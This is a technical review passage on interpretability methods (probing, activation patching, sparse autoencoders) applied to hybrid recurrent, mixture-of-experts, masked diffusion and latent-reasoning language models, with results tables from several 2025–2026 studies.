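Kale and colleagues used questions that take two steps. For example, in a story where the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to predict where the ball is. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a story where Alice is in the office into one where she is in the garden. If the vector contains the finished answer, the patch should favour "office". If it contains only the intermediate result "Alice", the model should retrieve her location from the second story and favour "garden".

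In all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, the patch carried "Alice" up to a late layer with attention, and the finished answer after that. In hybrids such as Nemotron-H, patches after the last attention layer no longer made the model look up Alice. A linear probe could still decode her name from the same vectors, but the remaining layers no longer used it in the way the patch tested.

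These patches changed what the model looks up, so they could not reveal what the remaining recurrent layers had stored about the new story. Kale and colleagues therefore patched the states of all recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The replacement states came from two versions of a story, identical except that Alice and Bob swapped places between the garden and the kitchen. Both versions asked about Carol's cup, so the states contained no precomputed answer about Alice. The patched model still received its own story as input, in which Alice was in the garden.

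In Nemotron-H, patching these states to place Alice in the kitchen raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by a factor of 2.7. Swapping two places unrelated to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. Further tests showed that the layers retrieved the place by Alice's name, not by the sentence's position in the list. The patch is very well controlled because the two versions contain the same words and differ only in who is where.

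The result seems to contradict Afendulev and colleagues, who conclude that the recurrent state isn't an addressable memory. Part of the disagreement comes from how the effect is measured. The patch clearly shifted the odds, by a factor of 2.7, but attention had already made "garden" so much more likely that the model's first choice didn't change. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution, the share of stories in which the place stored in the state replaced the original answer rose by 22 percentage points. A test that counts only correct answers would miss the smaller effect. The two groups also tested different models, so Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 may in fact be unable to retrieve facts this way.

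Results differ widely between models, even within one family. Kale and colleagues found the effect in four of seven hybrids. One of the exceptions, RecurrentGemma-9B, has a simpler state that a query can't address by key. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nano-12B-v2 didn't show the effect either, and they have the same kind of state as the models that did. Nano-9B-v2 showed it, although NVIDIA made that model by shrinking Nano-12B-v2. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the answers were numbers instead of places.

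## Mixture-of-experts and diffusion language models

Mixture-of-experts and diffusion language models both keep the transformer's attention, residual stream and stack of layers. A mixture-of-experts model changes only the MLP. A diffusion language model produces text in a different order and lets each position attend to the text on both sides.

### How a router picks experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router multiplies the residual stream vector h by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p, and only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs:

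output = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + …

Here E₁(h) is the output of the first chosen expert, and g₁ is its weight, which is that expert's probability divided by the sum of the chosen experts' probabilities. If k = 2 and the experts' probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375.

The number of experts varies between models. According to *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B routes each token to 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, so it uses only about 5.1 billion of its parameters per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

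### How a patch changes the route

A patch can change which experts run in later layers. Suppose the activation is a single number x, and a later layer has two experts. Expert A returns x and expert B returns 10 − x. The router sends x to A if x is below 3 and to B otherwise.

1. In the corrupted run, x = 2. The router picks A, and the output is 2.
2. A researcher patches in x = 4 from the clean run. The router now picks B, and the output is 6.
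3. The researcher repeats the patch but forces the router to stay with A. The output is 4.

The patch raised the output by 4. Of this, 2 came from the new activation passing through the old expert and 2 from the switch to B. But this split depends on which expert the researcher holds fixed. If B processes the token throughout, raising x from 2 to 4 lowers the output from 8 to 6. The direct effect is therefore +2 or −2, so a paper that reports it should specify which run the routing came from. Attribution patching wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gradient in the corrupted run passes through A alone and gives an estimate of 2.

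In a real model, the patched vector goes on to every later layer, and each has its own router. Researchers can at least record which experts ran, as *RouteVerify* (2026) did while swapping router scores between examples. The swap changed the chosen experts in 49 of 64 cases for GPT-OSS, 63 for a Gemma model and 61 for a model called Nano. Different texts therefore usually lead to different experts at the patched routers, but the experiment didn't measure how often an ordinary activation patch changes the experts, because the researchers replaced the scores directly. As a check on the code, they also patched each example with its own scores, which should change nothing.

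Holding the routing fixed stops the patch from switching experts, but the model may use the information by switching experts. If A always returned 0 and B always returned 1, x would affect the output only through the router, so patching x with fixed routing would have no effect. A compromise is to keep the same experts but recompute their routing weights from the current activation, as *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) does in a looped model.

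### One expert or several

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used fixed routing to test whether a single expert can account for a successful patch. They used 256 facts for each of two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B, which activates 2 of 8. They added noise to the subject's name, then restored the clean output of one whole mixture-of-experts layer at the last token. They chose the layer and the expert on half of the facts and tested them on the other half.

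To isolate one expert, they removed its contribution from the layer's output without letting another expert replace it or rescaling the remaining experts' weights. That expert's share is the layer's output with the expert minus its output without it. They then added the share from the clean run minus the share from the corrupted run to the layer's output in the corrupted run. The table shows how much each patch raised the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

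| Model | Whole layer restored | Chosen expert restored | Advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, layer 44 | 0.901 | 0.463 | 0.400 |
| Mixtral, layer 19 | 0.457 | 0.099 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. Restoring the same expert's contribution from a different fact had an effect of −0.032, so the patch contains information specific to the fact. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active ones, but the pair the router picked beat randomly sampled pairs by 0.303. Patching a whole layer can therefore work because of one prominent expert or a combination of experts.

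This result covers only one layer per model and only the last token, and no patch of the Qwen3 expert made the true answer the model's first choice. Holding the routing fixed in one layer doesn't keep it fixed in the layers above. Lu and colleagues had no dense model (one with an ordinary MLP in each layer) for comparison, and they don't attribute the difference between Qwen3 and Mixtral to the number of experts, since the two models differ in many other ways.

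The effect of ablating an expert may also depend on whether the router replaces it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) set the top expert's weights to zero, which removed its output without bringing in another expert. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", this cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. If the router had instead been barred from choosing that expert, it would have sent the token to the next one on its list, and the probability might have fallen less. *What Gets Activated* (2026) intervened on the router itself, changing an expert's routing score by one unit and measuring how far the model's output shifted.

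### Probes and dictionaries for experts

The residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model has a vector for every token, so researchers can probe it as usual. But an expert's neurons have values only for the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so the training data for a probe on those neurons is not a random sample of tokens.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) probed expert neurons with k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons. For many concepts, probes using a single neuron did nearly as well as probes using more, as measured by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Single-neuron probes did much worse in dense models. The paper concludes that sparse routing reduces superposition and gives many concepts a neuron of their own. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar advantage for mixture-of-experts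 models over dense models with about as many active parameters.

Two things weaken that conclusion. A mixture-of-experts model has far more neurons in total than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so the best single neuron comes from a larger pool. Also, a neuron that detects a concept well on a dataset built for that concept may respond to unrelated things on other data.

There is less evidence for SAEs. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) trained one on activations from DeepSeek-R1 to study whether routing depends on meaning. The personalization study trained crosscoders, which are SAEs fitted to two models at once, on models before and after personalization. Within the same model family, features for personalization were more clearly separated from the original model in mixture-of-experts versions than in dense ones. Mixtral did worse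 than a Llama model with a similar number of active parameters, so the study's claim covers only comparisons within a family. Neither result shows whether an SAE represents a mixture-of-experts model as faithfully as a dense one.

The output of a mixture-of-experts layer can jump when a small change in its input makes the router swap one expert for another. A transcoder with an ordinary ReLU can't reproduce such a jump exactly, because its output changes continuously with its input.

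### Filling in masked text

Most diffusion language models that researchers have studied are masked diffusion models. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a text, from almost none to almost all, with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the original tokens. To generate text, the model starts with a sequence of mask tokens. At each step it predicts every masked position at once, keeps some of the predictions, usually the most probable ones, and leaves the rest masked for the next step.

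A diffusion language model runs its whole network again at each denoising step, so "layer 12, position 5" refers to a different activation every time. Only the partly filled text carries over to the next step, unless the software also stores some activations to save time.

Much of the evidence comes from two models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, learned masked prediction from scratch. Dream, with 7 billion, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, so it still predicts the token *after* each position, as *MDPO* (2025) explains, while LLaDA predicts the token at that position. A researcher who reads both models at the same position would be one token off in one of them, and could mistake the offset for a difference between the models.

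### Which step to probe

Less of the text is masked at late denoising steps than at early ones, so a probe may succeed at one step and fail at another. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) probed LLaDA's activations at masked positions with 10%, 50% and 90% of the text hidden. Simple properties of the hidden word were much easier to decode when little was masked. The masking levels ranked in the same order with non-linear probes, so there is no sign that heavily masked states hold this information in a form that linear probes miss. The paper describes the test as a small sanity check.

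The activations also indicate how far generation has progressed. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the current step in LLaDA and Dream. In both models, the probes did well in the early and middle layers but no better than guessing the average step in the final layers. Small MLP probes lost less accuracy there. Steering the activations towards a later step made the models' predictions more confident, so the signal also affects the output.

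This creates a shortcut for other probes. For example, a probe for "the answer is correct" could score well by detecting late steps, if answers are more often correct by then. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same step would control for this, as shuffling within token positions did for probes on written reasoning.

*Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using a version of LLaDA that writes in chunks of 128 tokens and carries a few special vectors from one chunk to the next. Those vectors are an obvious place to probe. When probing for the final answer, the researchers used only the first chunk in which an answer appeared, so that later padding couldn't help the probe. The test set had only 51 problems.

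### One dictionary for all steps

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained SAEs on LLaDA, Dream, and the 124-million-parameter models MDLM and SEDD. Because activations shift with the share of text that is masked, they sampled all masking rates evenly and trained one SAE per layer for the whole denoising process. They then tracked features for topic, sentiment and style as the models generated text.

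In MDLM's deepest layer, topic features reached half of their growth after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the process. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues think is probably left over from its left-to-right training. An analyst who checked for a feature halfway through would find it in LLaDA but miss it in Dream. When Zhou and colleagues concentrated steering on the steps where a feature was growing, the text kept more of its quality for the same degree of control.

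*DLM-Scope* also shares each dictionary across masking rates, but trains separate ones for masked and visible positions. Its SAEs have about 16,000 entries and cover six layers each of Dream and LLaDA, with matching SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. In early layers of Dream, replacing the activations with sparse reconstructions sometimes improved the model's predictions. A perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged, so this improvement isn't evidence that the SAE is accurate.

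The same SAEs worked well for steering, especially in deep layers. On a score that combines how strongly the concept appears with how fluent the text is, Dream's best result at layer 27 was 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen. At layer 14, Qwen was slightly ahead, with 0.14 against 0.11. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers steered Dream's activations at all positions in each of 30 steps, and so steered the same position many times.

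These results show that a single dictionary can be useful across steps, but not that it is equally good at every step. An average of 80% of variance explained, for example, could come from 95% at late steps and 65% at early ones. Researchers could test this by training separate SAEs on narrow ranges of masking rates and comparing them with the shared SAE at each rate, using several seeds.

### Where patching finds facts

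Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues on two matched pairs of autoregressive and diffusion models, Llama 3 8B with LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream. They added noise to the subject's name and measured the probability of the answer's first token at the first masked position. In all four models, the early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token had a strong effect, as in the original study. The peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted equally well.

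Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, corrupted the prompt by masking the subject. This is a real advantage of diffusion models for patching, because a masked word is an input they saw constantly in training, while a noisy embedding is not. In LLaDA, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time gave two peaks, one in layers 0–8 and one in layers 18–25. When they tested single layers, the later peak turned out to be the sum of many small effects. In the early block, the parts worked together:

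| Restored in LLaDA | Share of the answer's probability recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |

When they let the subject's tokens in layer 0 attend only to the words for the relation, such as "is located in", 84% of the attention effect remained. In a left-to-right model, the subject's tokens can't attend to a relation that comes after them. So the site is the same as in ordinary transformers, but the vector there holds a mixture of the subject and the question about it. The pattern also appeared in Dream, and when the subject and object were exchanged.

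*TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict both. It reports that the familiar MLP site disappears in LLaDA, and that the effect lies in the residual stream of layers 8–19 at the second and third of eight steps. However, its map averages only eight facts, and it patched one layer at a time, so a site spread over several MLPs would be easy to miss. Guo and colleagues found that eight MLPs together recovered most of the answer, although no single one recovered more than about 0.03.

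Yao and colleagues also measured the patch's effect at later steps. By then the model has recomputed the patched activation, so the patch can matter only through the tokens filled in at its own step. An activation might strongly favour the right answer and still score zero if the patch changed none of those tokens. For the same reason, an intervention usually has to be repeated. Their method for making a model forget facts lowered the log-probability of those facts by 83 when it acted at every step, and by 32 when it acted at a single step.

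Work on circuits in masked diffusion models is only beginning. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), which traces how these models continue repeated sequences, calls mechanistic research on them "still emerging". *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies how circuits change when developers convert a left-to-right model into a masked diffusion model.

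### Answers longer than one token

A diffusion model predicts each masked position separately, which makes it harder to choose which output to measure when patching. Suppose a model has narrowed a two-token answer to "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. It gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. Multiplying these predictions gives "New York" and "New Angeles" the same probability, 25%. Once the model has filled in "New", its prediction for the second position changes to "York". A patching score taken before that step doesn't measure the answer the model would write.

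The number of masks also reveals the length of the answer. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) warns that this can strongly bias the model, so it uses only single-token answers. Single-token answers make the comparison fair, but they can hide a failure, as Park and Jo found when they edited facts in the MLPs they had located. The table gives the percentage of 200 edits that worked for each length of the new answer.

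| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The uncorrected method computes each edit with the whole answer masked, but the model also sees partly filled answers during generation. In LLaDA, revealing only the first correct token made a later token wrong in 33–53% of the cases that had worked when everything was masked. The corrected version includes partly filled answers when it computes the edit, and keeps the same layers and weight-update rule. Most of the failure therefore came from computing edits only on fully masked answers. The remaining failure at four tokens may come from the model or from an incomplete correction.

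### Separating architecture from setup

Matched pairs like Qwen2.5 and Dream can't fully separate the two explanations, because Dream also trained on another 580 billion tokens. A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one left-to-right model and train both on the same further text, one to predict the next token and the other to fill in masks. Both would also learn the same invented facts, so researchers would know what to look for. They would apply the same probe, patch or SAE to both copies, and in the diffusion copy vary the step, the number of masks, the form of corruption and the position where they read the answer. If the method worked on the left-to-right copy and also on the diffusion copy in some reasonable setup, the original failure came from the setup. If it failed on the diffusion copy in every setup and across several training runs, the change to diffusion would be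 the likely cause.

For mixture-of-experts models, researchers would keep one copy dense and, in the other, turn each MLP into several experts with a router before the further training. They would patch the mixture-of-experts copy with its routing left free, fixed to that of the corrupted run, and fixed to that of the clean run. If an effect appeared in the dense copy but under none of these three conditions, that would suggest the architecture caused the difference. Lu and colleagues likewise say that isolating architectural causes would require models with matched training and tokenization.

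## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

A latent reasoning model passes vectors from one step to the next until it answers, unlike a diffusion language model, which passes only text. Interpretability researchers have mainly studied two latent reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI.

### How vectors replace the written steps

An ordinary language model that writes out its reasoning turns each final-layer activation h into a token and reads that token's embedding as the next input. Picking a token discards most of what h contains. In GPT-2 small, h is a list of 768 numbers, whereas a choice among 50,257 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits. Coconut and CODI skip the choice:

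Coconut: next input = h

CODI: next input = MLP(h)

The MLP here is a small extra network with two layers. A marker after the question starts the process, and another ends it after a fixed number of steps, usually six. The model then writes its answer as text.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how both designs learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and training replaces the steps with vectors in stages. If the solution is "3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24", the first stage replaces "3 + 5 = 8" with vectors while the model still writes the rest, and the last stage leaves only vectors and the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so it doesn't specify what a vector should contain.

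CODI trains one network in two modes at the same time. In one mode it writes the steps, and in the other it uses vectors:

loss = loss on the written steps and answer + loss on the answer after the vectors + λ|h_written − h_vectors|

The last term compares the two modes' activations at a single token just before the answer. It pulls the vector mode towards the state the model reaches after writing out its reasoning in words.

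Each latent vector has its own position and passes through every layer, and later positions can attend to it. Probes and patches can therefore be applied at definite sites, unlike in models that repeat layers at one position, such as looped transformers or the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The logit lens also has an advantage here, because the output matrix is normally applied to final-layer activations. But the model never has to produce a token from these particular activations, so they may not be in a format that the matrix can decode.

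Two things complicate patching. The model computes each vector from the one before, so a patch on the second vector also changes the third to sixth. The model can also attend to the question at every step, so it may recompute whatever a patch has removed.

### A word problem in six steps

In one example problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The team has 3 + 5 = 8 members after the first round. They recruit 8 × 2 = 16 people, for a total of 8 + 16 = 24.

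Dilgren and Wiegreffe extend an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B a thousand problems of this kind, built from 20 templates and the numbers 1 to 10. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. It never showed 24, which fits the training data, where the written solutions left out the final step. Most of the other readings were unlikely tokens with no obvious meaning. The lens also showed the correct intermediate values, with high probability, on problems the model then got wrong, so a correct reading is a poor guide to whether the model used the value properly.

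To test whether the values matter, the researchers overwrote one vector at a time with one of three replacements:

- the average vector from other prompts with the same intermediate values
- the average vector from prompts with different intermediate values
- a random vector

Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from prompts that shared the same value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from prompts with a different value lowered it noticeably. Neither replacement affected accuracy for the other vectors. The patch is well designed because averaging over many prompts removes most details specific to each story and keeps the number they share. Replacing the last two vectors with random ones did not lower accuracy either, so the model seems to need no further vectors once it has processed the second value.

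A drop in accuracy could still mean that the wrong number merely confused the model, so the researchers checked whether a patch led to a *specific* wrong answer. If the fifth vector comes from problems where the second step gives 20, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. It gave the predicted answer much more often than with a random patch, but still not very often. The patch changed only one vector, and the question still pointed to the old answer.

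The researchers tested how much the model relies on the latent vectors by hiding the numbers in the question. They replaced the question's activations with averages over 50 versions of the same template, which kept the story but blurred the numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Average vectors from other problems worked just as well when those problems had the same intermediate values, but didn't improve accuracy when the values differed. So the two stored numbers are enough on their own for some problems, but the model also uses the question to get most of its correct answers.

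### Readable at six positions, restorable at the first few

Liang and Pan used a more artificial task, in which they knew every intermediate value. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, they trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply and add repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the model has to compute

3 × 5 + 1 = 16

16 × 2 + 1 = 33

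The intermediate value, 16 in this example, could be decoded at all six latent positions. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes' confidence approached 1.

Patching gave a different result. The researchers changed the second input (the 5) and then restored the clean residual stream at one position. Restoring it at the opening marker, after the second layer, brought accuracy back to 100%. Patching the first latent position restored about 80% and patching the second about 70% in the earlier layers. Patching later positions restored nothing.

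The answer position can read the value from the third or fourth latent position, even though patching those later copies did nothing. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the markers and all six latent positions, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then unblocked one source at a time. Unblocking any one of the first four latent positions was enough to recover most of the accuracy.

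The two results are compatible because patching the first position changes all the vectors that follow, while patching the fourth leaves wrong values at the first three, which the model may still use to produce its answer. The fifth and sixth positions were the only ones where both tests found a value that could be decoded but no sign that the model used it.

The model handles the last input (the 2) differently. Probes could not find it at any latent position but found it easily at the answer position, where attention copies it from the question and the model performs the final step. If CODI on Llama handles word problems similarly, that would help explain why its vectors alone were seldom enough once the question's numbers were blurred.

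With three steps, the model formed both intermediate values in its vectors. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values could be decoded, even in chains of 31 steps. Liang and Pan attribute this to the task, which keeps only the remainder after division by 50, so many steps lose information. For example, 3 × 10 + 1 and 8 × 10 + 1 both leave a remainder of 31, so after this step the model no longer needs to represent whether the earlier value was 3 or 8. About 59% of the possible multipliers lose information in this way, so the answer often depends mainly on the last few inputs.

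With a prime divisor such as 41, no step loses information, and a model has to keep track of the whole chain. Accuracy fell sharply with such divisors, and even the last intermediate could no longer be decoded. A second task, which used arbitrary lookup tables instead of arithmetic, gave the same contrast. The point at which intermediates disappear therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model, and four steps isn't a general limit.

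### Counting positions

*Scratchpad Thinking* also studies CODI and describes a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. Interventions on numerical features did the most damage at even steps. When the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after odd steps. A forum post, neverix's shortform, reproduces part of this on the GPT-2 version of CODI. There, the logit lens showed intermediate results at odd-numbered vectors and seemingly random characters at even ones.

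The logit lens readings of the third and fifth vectors in Llama fit the pattern, since 3 and 5 are odd. The interventions seem not to fit, because overwriting the fourth vector in Llama had no effect, while in GPT-2 the even steps were the sensitive ones. If the count starts from zero, the third and fifth vectors become numbers 2 and 4, and the interventions fit but the readings do not. This is a real possibility, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe count from zero, and a model with six latent steps produces seven vectors if one includes the vector computed at the opening marker.

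All of these results would be consistent if the Llama patches acted on vectors as they left a step and the GPT-2 interventions acted on activations inside the next step. The vector that leaves step 3 is the same one that enters step 4. If the model computes 8 at step 3, the lens will find 8 in the vector leaving that step, and an intervention at step 4 will disturb the same 8 after it arrives. Knowing only whether a step is odd or even isn't enough to check this explanation. A comparison needs the exact site, including the layer and whether the vector is entering or leaving the step.

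Even if the two studies agree, the cycle isn't a general property of latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw no alternation in Coconut, and in CODI on Llama they saw positions with and without calculations but no clear alternation between them. *Latent reasoning sprint 2*, another forum post, describes a linear probe that separated intermediate values from final answers and responded most strongly at step 3, followed by step 5. Such differences are a reason to train a separate probe for each position. The post also reports that a tuned lens trained on CODI's vectors failed on other activations, so the trained lens did not transfer even though the same procedure ran on both.

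*Scratchpad Thinking* is also the only one of these studies to use sparse autoencoders. It combined SAE-based probing for numerical information with attention analysis and patching. The result suggests that SAEs can be useful on latent vectors, but researchers would need the usual controls with other seeds and plain probes to show that SAE features are the units in which CODI stores numbers. If storing and calculating steps differ, researchers should also report the reconstruction error separately for each step.

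### Whether the answer needs the vectors

Explaining what a vector contains has limited value if the model would give the same answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the vectors affected the answer by inserting the closing marker early, after zero to five vectors, which forces the model to answer. They used arithmetic word problems and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. A typical chain of reasoning in the puzzles is "Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus."

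The table shows the percentage of its reasoning each model completed before its answer stopped changing. "Written" refers to separate models that write out their steps.

| Task | Base model | Written | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-2 small | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.2 1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 small | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
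| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 small | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. Yet Coconut had seemed to benefit from its vectors on these puzzles, since its GPT-2 version solved 98.0% of ProsQA, while a GPT-2 trained only to answer directly solved 76.0%.

That comparison does not show the effect of reasoning in vectors alone, because Coconut had also trained on the written solutions and the direct model had not. To isolate that effect, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that can answer directly, write out their steps, or use vectors, depending on a marker in the prompt. All three modes share the same weights and training data. The values are accuracies in percent.

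| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, written | Arithmetic, vectors | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 small | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 small | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 |

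The advantage on ProsQA disappears because it came from the training, which a model can benefit from without using vectors when it answers. In arithmetic, the vectors helped CODI on GPT-2 by about six points and otherwise made little difference. The results for CODI on Llama are not stable, though. The experiment with the team problem used the same three-mode design and found a gain of 4.9 points, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points. Both results are far below the 24.7-point advantage originally reported for separately trained models.

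These arithmetic results don't contradict the early-stopping test. The early-stopping test measures how much a model depends on its vectors, while the arithmetic test measures how much better it does with them than it could without. A model trained only in the vector mode may depend on its vectors even if it might have learned to manage without them by practising direct answers.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) added controls to this kind of test in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained several models from GPT-2 small on arithmetic and ProsQA. One control follows Coconut's training but, instead of feeding anything back, takes a learned "pause" token as input at each latent position, the same for every question. Another keeps the feedback but mixes up the order of the training stages 30% of the time. They then tested the models with all latent positions removed (accuracies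 in percent).

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Again, the vectors are important in arithmetic but not in the logic puzzles. However, Coconut with mixed stages got better at arithmetic without its vectors, perhaps because it had trained more with fewer vectors. If so, the large drop in ordinary Coconut may come partly from testing it in a format that its training had stopped using, as well as from the lost information.

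Removing vectors can also hide their influence, because the model can compensate for the loss through self-repair, as GPT-2 small does when attention heads are removed. Aswal and colleagues therefore patched activations between problems with different answers and measured how much each patch restored the clean run's output distribution. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors had no effect. On arithmetic, restoring a single position recovered a little, and restoring all latent positions together recovered more than restoring the question did in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. So on arithmetic, the vectors carry information that the model uses, spread over several positions.

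Aswal and colleagues also searched for the directions in each vector to which the loss was most sensitive, and multiplied the activation along them by up to 100. On the logic puzzles, this changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-token model more often than scaling random directions did, although deleting the same directions had no effect. They conclude that the use of vectors is a matter of degree. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because such large changes may push the model outside its normal range, as can happen when researchers steer SAE features far beyond their natural strength.

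In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view and call the early vectors critical "causal hubs", but the effects they measured are modest. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Small edits that pushed an early vector towards the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers, which shows that the vectors can steer the model. But transplanting a whole sequence of vectors from one problem into another changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. If the vectors held a complete plan that the model followed, transplanting them should have changed far more answers.

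### Searching several paths at once

Latent reasoning is attractive partly because a vector might hold several candidate solutions at once, while a model reasoning in text has to commit to one. Researchers call this superposition too, but holding several lines of reasoning in one vector goes beyond the term's other meaning, which is storing many features along overlapping directions. In a puzzle about Tom, the first vector might represent all the categories one step away from him, the second all those two steps away, and so on, until the model reaches the category in question. This procedure is called breadth-first search.

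The original evidence for search came from switching Coconut back to text after a few vectors and reading the probabilities it gave to the categories at each distance. The probability was spread over several candidates at first, then concentrated on those leading to the right answer. Aswal and colleagues reproduced this pattern, but found it equally in the pause-token model, which has no feedback and so can't pass a growing set of candidates from vector to vector. Mixing up the training stages reversed the pattern even with the feedback in place, so the pattern seems to follow from the order of training. Most of the probability was also on categories that lead to the right answer, whereas a real search would have to keep considering wrong candidates for a while.

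*The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reaches a similar conclusion by probing for the entities in the puzzle and applying the logit lens. Coconut reached 96.6% accuracy without any latent vectors, apparently by extracting the answer directly from the question. The paper also examined Soft Thinking, which needs no training and replaces the chosen token with a mixture of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities (*INTACT*, 2026). The input is therefore a superposition by construction, but the models converged on a single interpretation within the first few layers.

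The evidence against parallel search in these models is strong, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a model might still carry out some form of search while it reads the question, or only when it has its vectors. In the second case, the answer wouldn't need the search. Neither result rules out that another model, trained on puzzles it can't solve from the question alone, would learn to search in its vectors.

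### Decoding whole solutions

Since the vectors matter in arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked whether a complete solution can be read from them. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut on GPT-2, the top ten logit lens tokens at vector 0 included 3 and 10, and the top token at vector 1 was 30. The tokens at vector 3 included 5 and 8, and vector 4 gave 40. The model then answered 70.

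They wrote a program that works backwards from the answer and checks whether the numbers used in each step of a known correct solution appear before that step's result. Problems had a median of five valid solutions, and the program accepted any of them. For correctly answered problems, it found a complete solution in 65% of cases in Coconut on GPT-2, and in 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. Coconut on Llama and both CODI models usually showed the results of steps without the numbers that went into them. For these models, the program found a solution in 65–71% of cases with the question's numbers and in only 8–17% without them.

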